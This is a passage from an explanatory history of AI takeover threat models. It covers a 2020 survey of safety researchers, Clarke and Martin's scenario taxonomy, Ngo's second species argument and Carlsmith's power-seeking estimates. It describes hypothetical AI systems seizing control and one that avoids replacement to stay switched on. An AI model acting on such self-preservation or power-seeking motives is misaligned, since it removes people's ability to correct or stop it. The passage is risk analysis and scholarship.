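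It was also unclear whether individuals had changed their minds. One respondent to Garfinkel thought that most people he knew had kept roughly their 2017 views, and that a younger generation had arrived who agreed more with Christiano, which he suggested was because they had trained in machine learning. Shah, one of the people he had named, said that his own experience was closer to Garfinkel's. He added that he had been studying programming languages and had moved to machine learning because he already thought it was the more promising approach.

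### What researchers believed in 2020

In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance and received 75 replies (56%). They asked respondents to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely it was that each of several scenarios had been responsible. Earlier surveys, which Scott Alexander described in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, had measured how likely experts thought AI was to cause a catastrophe. A short version of the results appeared in June 2021 as *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*.

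The choices were a takeover by a single AI system that "quickly becomes sufficiently capable for complete world domination", the two parts of Christiano's 2019 account as separate scenarios, a war made worse by AI, deliberate misuse, and anything else. The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%. The median for "Other scenarios" was 20%, and respondents described several in their comments that nobody had written up in public.

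The average answers, which Martin later reported, were a little higher, at 16% for the single-system takeover, 16% for Part II and 18% for Part I. The single-system takeover therefore received about a third of the probability that respondents gave to these three misaligned AI scenarios, and about a sixth of the total. Specialists no longer treated it as the default, but no other scenario had replaced it.

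The respondents also disagreed a great deal. A quarter of them gave the single-system takeover 5% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. Nearly two thirds of respondents gave 10% or less to each of at least three scenarios. The median respondent rated their confidence in their answers at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant they had picked the answers at random.

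The most direct evidence of a change is that 69% of respondents said they thought a single-system takeover was less likely than they had in their first year in the field. The arrival of new people cannot explain this, so it supports Garfinkel's impression that individuals had changed their minds. But Clarke, Carlier and Schuett warned that respondents might just have come to think some other disaster would happen first, without becoming more sceptical of a fast takeoff.

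The survey had several limitations. Because the question assumed a catastrophe, someone who thought the danger was one in a thousand counted as much as someone who thought it was one in two. The survey probably missed people who had stopped worrying about AI and left the field. Its definition of a catastrophe due to AI was broad enough to include a nuclear war that an aligned AI could have prevented, and one respondent remembered being unsure whether to count such cases. The researchers said they would do many things differently another time.

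The single-system option also combined two claims, that one AI wins and that it becomes powerful quickly. A respondent who expected one AI to pull ahead after years of gradual progress, as Kokotajlo had described, had no obvious option except "other". The figures therefore show how far support had fallen for a sudden single winner, but they could understate support for a single winner of any kind.

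The change also spread unevenly beyond these organisations. In 2024, Kasirzadeh still wrote that discussions of existential risk from AI conventionally focus on abrupt events, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence.

### Sorting the scenarios

The survey had combined factors that could vary independently. Clarke and Martin (2021) separated them in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, published that September. They defined an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems make the most consequential decisions about the future and have goals that people would not want. They compared seven published scenarios by three main variables: whether AI capability jumps suddenly, whether one system or many take over, and what kind of misalignment causes the takeover.

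The third variable is whether the misalignment is outer or inner. *Outer* misalignment means that developers reward the wrong thing, and the system learns to want what they reward. *Inner* misalignment means that the system ends up with some other goal, whatever the developers reward. For example, a company might train a system to raise the company's share price. The failure is outer if the system comes to care about the share price and ruins the company's customers to increase it. The failure is inner if the system comes to care about staying switched on, and raises the share price only because it would otherwise be replaced.

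Clarke and Martin also looked at secondary variables, including competition and how a takeover becomes irreversible. The classic takeover and Critch's production web differ on nearly all of them.

| Variable | Classic single-system takeover | Production web |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Sudden jump | Gradual progress |
| Number of AI systems | One | Many |
| Misalignment | Outer or inner, depending on the version | Outer, because firms train their systems to maximise output |
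| Competitive pressure | Not especially important | Very strong, or people would stop in time |
| When it becomes irreversible | After the intelligence explosion | Once the systems can make sure that people cannot stop them |

A slower takeoff makes a single winner less likely, but speed does not determine the number of winners. In these two scenarios, a sudden jump produces one winner and gradual progress produces many. Clarke and Martin also found an example of each remaining combination. In Critch's flash economy there is a sudden jump, but several systems share the Earth. In Kokotajlo's scenario progress is gradual, but one AI eventually defeats everybody.

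The classification also shows that the gradual stories with the worst endings assume the most reckless societies. Clarke and Martin arranged these stories partly by how far the systems' goals are from what people want. In Part I of Christiano's 2019 account, the measures are rich enough that things go on looking good for a long time, and Clarke and Martin guessed that the systems might be about as likely as not to leave some people alone. In the production web, the goal is so crude that extinction is the only likely outcome. But crude goals also cause more visible accidents, which give people more warning, so only much stronger competition can explain why they carry on. Quick repairs could weaken the protection this warning gives if they stop small accidents without fixing the cause, because the same fault would then appear later in more powerful systems.

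Critch might have disputed his place in the table, because Clarke and Martin treated the production web as an alignment failure. They thereby sided with Christiano in the argument over whether loyal firms would let their owners starve. Their definition of takeover also excluded disasters in which AI never holds power, such as Critch's flash war.

### One argument for one winner or many

Some researchers sorted the scenarios, while others looked for an argument that would hold in most of them. Ngo came to think that several of the reasons he had listed in 2019 were parts of a single argument, which he set out in 2020 in *AGI Safety from First Principles*. The *second species* argument, as he called it, is that people will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, that those systems will act as agents with large-scale goals, that the goals will conflict with what people want,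 and that the systems will therefore gain control of humanity's future.

The name comes from a comparison with other apes. Humans decide what happens to gorillas and chimpanzees, mostly because of human intelligence. No individual human conquered the chimpanzees, and humans fought one another throughout, so the comparison makes it easy to picture many AI systems gaining control without a leader or a plan. Ngo considered this possibility as well as a takeover by one system, and thought the outcome would depend on how fast AI developed, how well people understood AI systems, how they deployed them, and how well they coordinated.

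Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, thought the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. He pointed out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, while people can shape the AI they build. In *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (2021), he therefore broke the worry down into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones were true. He focused mainly on systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power (such as research or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would do for them. He called these APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems.

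| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways, with a large impact, such as over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% |
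| 5. Some of this power-seeking grows, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these estimates come to about 5%. Carlsmith called the figure highly unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Someone who now treats the first premise as certain and keeps his other numbers would get about 8%. Because his argument is a chain, it is open to the criticism that Sotala had tried to answer. But each of Carlsmith's steps is broad enough to include many routes, and he discussed how multiplying such estimates can mislead.

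Carlsmith's six premises include neither a sudden jump nor a single winner. He said he was less concerned than some earlier writers with very rapid progress, self-improvement or one actor dominating the world. He later confirmed that he meant the argument to cover one system or many, and fast or slow takeoff. He knew that Adamczewski, Garfinkel and Ngo had written about a shift in the arguments, and he saw some of it himself, but he thought the basic idea had stayed much the same: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if their goals were faulty, they might have reason to disempower people.

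Carlsmith first considers many systems jointly in the fourth premise, where he counts the damage they do collectively. The fifth premise is the decisive one because it includes the words "in aggregate". Suppose a thousand AI systems, built by different firms for different purposes, each gain lasting control of 0.09% of the world's factories, farms and power stations. Any one of them might lose a fight with a large army, but together they control 90%. If people can never get it back, the fifth premise is true, even if no system has beaten the others and they have never communicated.

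The requirement that disempowerment be permanent is harder to meet. If governments could retake the factories from one system at a time, the thousand seizures would be a series of expensive crimes, and the premise would be false. For the loss to last, something must stop governments from retaking them, such as the dependence or resistance that Clarke had described for Part I of Christiano's account. At this stage of the argument, Carlsmith considered warnings, competition for power and people's efforts to correct the problem. He thought it somewhat more likely than not that humanity would avoid permanent disempowerment even after a trillion dollars of damage.

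His argument is also narrower than the gradual accounts. It covers only systems that seek power because of problems with their own objectives, so it excludes a dictator with perfectly obedient machines and a war between two countries whose AI works exactly as intended. But sceptics can identify the specific premises they doubt. Garfinkel's expectation that developers would notice faults in time, for instance, implies a much lower probability for the third or fourth premise, while a reader who thinks that people would recover even from large failures can assign a lower probability to the fifth.
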